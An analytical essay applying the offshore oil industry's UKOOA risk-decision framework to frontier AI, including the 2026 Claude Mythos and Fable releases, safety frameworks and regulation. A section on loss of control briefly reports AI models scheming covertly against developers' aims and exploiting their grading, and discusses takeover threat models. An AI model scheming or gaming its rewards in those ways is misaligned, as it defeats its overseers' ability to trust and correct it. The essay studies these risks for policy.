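The industry has since revised the guidance again. The trade body, now called OEUK, sells Issue 3.1 for £250 and gives it free to members. According to OEUK's catalogue, this issue describes a "three-tiered approach" for all stages of offshore energy operations, with advice on engaging stakeholders and examples on tolerability and uncertainty. The catalogue gives no publication date.

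## What does the framework say when the decision is about frontier AI?

No published proposal appears to apply the UKOOA framework to frontier AI by name, so the application here is new. It uses the 2014 revision, whose criteria are more explicit than the original's. AI researchers have borrowed other tools from the same safety tradition, with mixed results.

### What AI researchers have borrowed

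A company deciding whether to release a model could set a limit on risk, such as the chance that the model helps someone acquire a biological weapon, or on the model's capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, preferred risk limits in principle but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle a decision. They recommended using a risk limit to help set a capability limit, then deciding mainly by testing the model's capabilities.

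Many engineering codes work similarly, in that someone answers a hard question about risk once and other people then apply a simpler test. The danger, which the marine report found in adapted ship rules, is that people can get used to a test without knowing whether passing it keeps the risk low enough.

Developers have also adopted the safety case, but according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), theirs differ a good deal from the ones engineers write. After training a model, a developer typically argues that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers argue mainly from the decisions they made throughout an engine's development, and a test such as firing birds at the engine is only one part of the argument.

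Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer can stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing it. Using a finite value doesn't help much either. At HSE's £2,264,000 per death, eight billion deaths would be valued at about £18,000 trillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth £18 billion, before allowing for gross disproportion. Nobody can measure such a small change in that risk, so the answer would depend on a guess.

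*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option against many possible futures instead of one best estimate. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

ALARP is easier to apply to an AI model with one narrow task. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, tested a model that detects weld defects in X-ray images. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. On 246 test images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with porosity as sound. The researchers then compared the cost of relying on the model, a human inspector assumed to be perfect, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks any weld that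 the model flags as seriously damaged. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the hybrid was cheapest when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds were sound.

This works because there are only a few kinds of defect and each has a known repair cost, whereas nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Di Francesco and colleagues also treat the model's risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary break-even test, and UK law requires more. Norway's offshore regulator called in 2025 for caution about AI on installations, but it was also concerned with how operators use AI, which is a separate question from whether a developer should train or release a frontier model.

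### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the UKOOA framework for either decision. Classified by the 2014 factors, and set beside a routine security control, the decisions look like this:

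| Factor | Who should get Mythos Preview? (April) | Release Fable 5 to everyone? (June) | Require two-step login for engineers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | C: no established practice for a model this good at hacking | B/C: first general release of the class, after two months of limited use | A: normal business |
| Risk and uncertainty | C: testers unsure what it could attack | C: unclear how well the safeguards would hold | A: well understood |
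| Stakeholder influence | C: national security concerns | C: national security concerns | A: little outside interest |
| **Overall** | **C** | **C, but closer to B** | **A** |

The best evidence on the April decision comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen benchmarks. In exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

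The measuring tools were also weak. Scores on several benchmarks were close to the maximum, so the benchmarks could hardly distinguish Mythos Preview from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a "step up" over previous models, but Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Unproven methods and disagreement among experts are signs of a type C decision. So is the reaction of outsiders such as the think tank IAPS, whose *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

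Restricting access fits the precautionary approach. If a company can't show that its model is unable to break into well-defended systems, it should assume that the model can. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that OpenAI had launched it without a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

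However, the restriction also kept the model from defenders outside the programme. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that much of the increase may come from higher spending on the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. But if the model did help, defenders without access missed that help, and under the revision, companies are to count the risks to everyone affected.

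By June the main uncertainty was whether the safeguards would work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underneath, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 sends an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the newer model's abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model isn't capable enough to complete them.

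Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, which also resembles the precautionary approach. They trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, a figure that measures how often they might disrupt customers' work. To move the decision to type B, a company would need evidence of how often a determined attacker gets past the safeguards, and that evidence would have to convince outside experts.

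Under the revision, the company would also have to justify the change from April. Oil & Gas UK ranks removing a hazard first, then preventing an accident, then detecting and controlling one, and finally limiting the harm and evacuating. If two measures reduce risk equally, the company should prefer the higher-ranked one. Keeping a model away from potential attackers prevents misuse, so it ranks above a filter, which has to detect misuse. The rule against reverse ALARP concerns equipment that has broken, but the same logic would require a company to justify withdrawing a precaution. Anthropic would have to show that the safeguards protected the public about as well as restricted access had, or that the original reason for the restriction no longer applied.

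The login decision needs none of this, because security staff understand stolen passwords and can start from written guidance, such as the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. An engineer can follow the guidance and a colleague can check the result. Whether standard controls would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model is a much harder question, and the company should classify it separately.

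### When almost everything is type C

Sorting decisions about frontier AI may add little if nearly every major one is type C. That type covers both the release of Fable 5 and a training run that might produce a model nobody can control. Oil & Gas UK asks only that precaution match the uncertainty and the possible danger, so it leaves the hardest comparison, between decisions like these two, to judgement.

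Still, a type C label rules out some common arguments. A company can't release a model just because a cost-benefit calculation favours it, or average a worrying test result with a reassuring one. It also can't call a risk tolerable when the uncertainty is larger than the safety margin.

Releasing a model also involves many smaller decisions. The marine report split the plan to scrap a structure in Portsmouth harbour into parts, and a developer could split a release the same way. Login rules would be type A. The sensitivity of a filter might be type B once the developer has data on false alarms and missed attacks. Senior managers could then concentrate on whether to release the model at all.

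The types may be most useful for spotting drift. In September, Anthropic again released one version generally and kept the other for approved users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Each repetition makes such a release look more like normal business, which points towards type B. But the models are becoming more capable, so experience with the last one may not apply to the next. If a company recorded its reasons each time, an outsider could check whether it had relaxed because the evidence improved or because its staff had got used to the risk.

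### Good practice that developers write themselves

Under the revised framework, every decision must at least meet good practice. In frontier AI, developers mostly write that practice themselves, and many of the hazards are still poorly understood.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the commitments in twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest standard, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

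The right-hand column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **51%** |

The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and a process can earn credit even if it is badly designed. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. Even so, the results suggest that a minimum based on what most developers promise would be very low.

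The revision has a partial defence. A lack of established good practice is itself a sign of type C, so a developer that met a thin industry standard would still have to add detailed analysis and precautions. A regulator could also base good practice on the best existing commitments instead of the typical ones. This would help most with governance, where companies have plenty to copy from one another, and least with risk analysis, where even the best commitments are weak.

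The offshore industry also wrote much of its own good practice, but HSE could refuse to accept a safety case. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer in California faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

### Is loss of control a hypothetical hazard?

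The revision excludes hypothetical hazards that no evidence supports, and experts disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take over. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they could learn to exploit the grading.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong aims, as a speculative risk.

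Much of this disagreement is about how likely a takeover is and how soon it could come. HSE's conditions for precaution allow for remote possibilities and accept a plausible causal hypothesis, which Christiano has offered. There is also some evidence for an early step towards a takeover. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A new training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Scheming in a test is a long way from a takeover, but it is some evidence of the risk, so "no evidence" is a poor description.

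Stelling and colleagues found that Cohere's policy excludes risks from AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, because the company considers research on them methodologically immature. Under HSE's conditions, however, immature research is a reason for precaution when there is otherwise good reason to fear serious harm.

A company using the framework can therefore list the hazard, and expert disagreement makes the decision type C. But the framework doesn't determine which precaution to take. If Christiano is right about what training rewards, delaying the next training run may matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, and a single developer can't do much of that.

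### Who decides on the public's behalf

Under the 1999 seniority scale, a company's senior managers make type C decisions. Offshore, the people most at risk are usually workers, and Oil & Gas UK says their tolerability limit is ten times higher than the public's because they benefit directly from the activity. But a hospital patient harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that helped carry it out. The managers who approved the model's release would have weighed that patient's safety against their own company's revenue.

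HSE says a regulator should weigh society's concerns and set rules within which companies decide. Koessler and colleagues similarly call regulators the most legitimate actors to define limits on risk from frontier AI. The framework assumes that such a regulator exists. If it were applied to frontier AI without one, companies would be deciding without rules that reflect society's concerns.

A regulator could also have a say in individual decisions. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimated risk exceeded a limit might have to notify the regulator, who could have the power to veto the decision. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a similar arrangement to the US Senate, in which an agency would license work on the most capable models and could revoke licences. Critics of such plans warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies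 it is supposed to control.

The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading developer helps to design rules that competitors would have to follow. It is a good reason to have other people write the rules, but not to leave the decision to senior managers, since that would give the developers even more control.

The US government has already overridden a release decision. Within ten days of the June launch, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). An export order controls who may use a model that already exists, whereas a licensing agency could intervene before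 a developer trains a model, when it could still prevent the hazard altogether.
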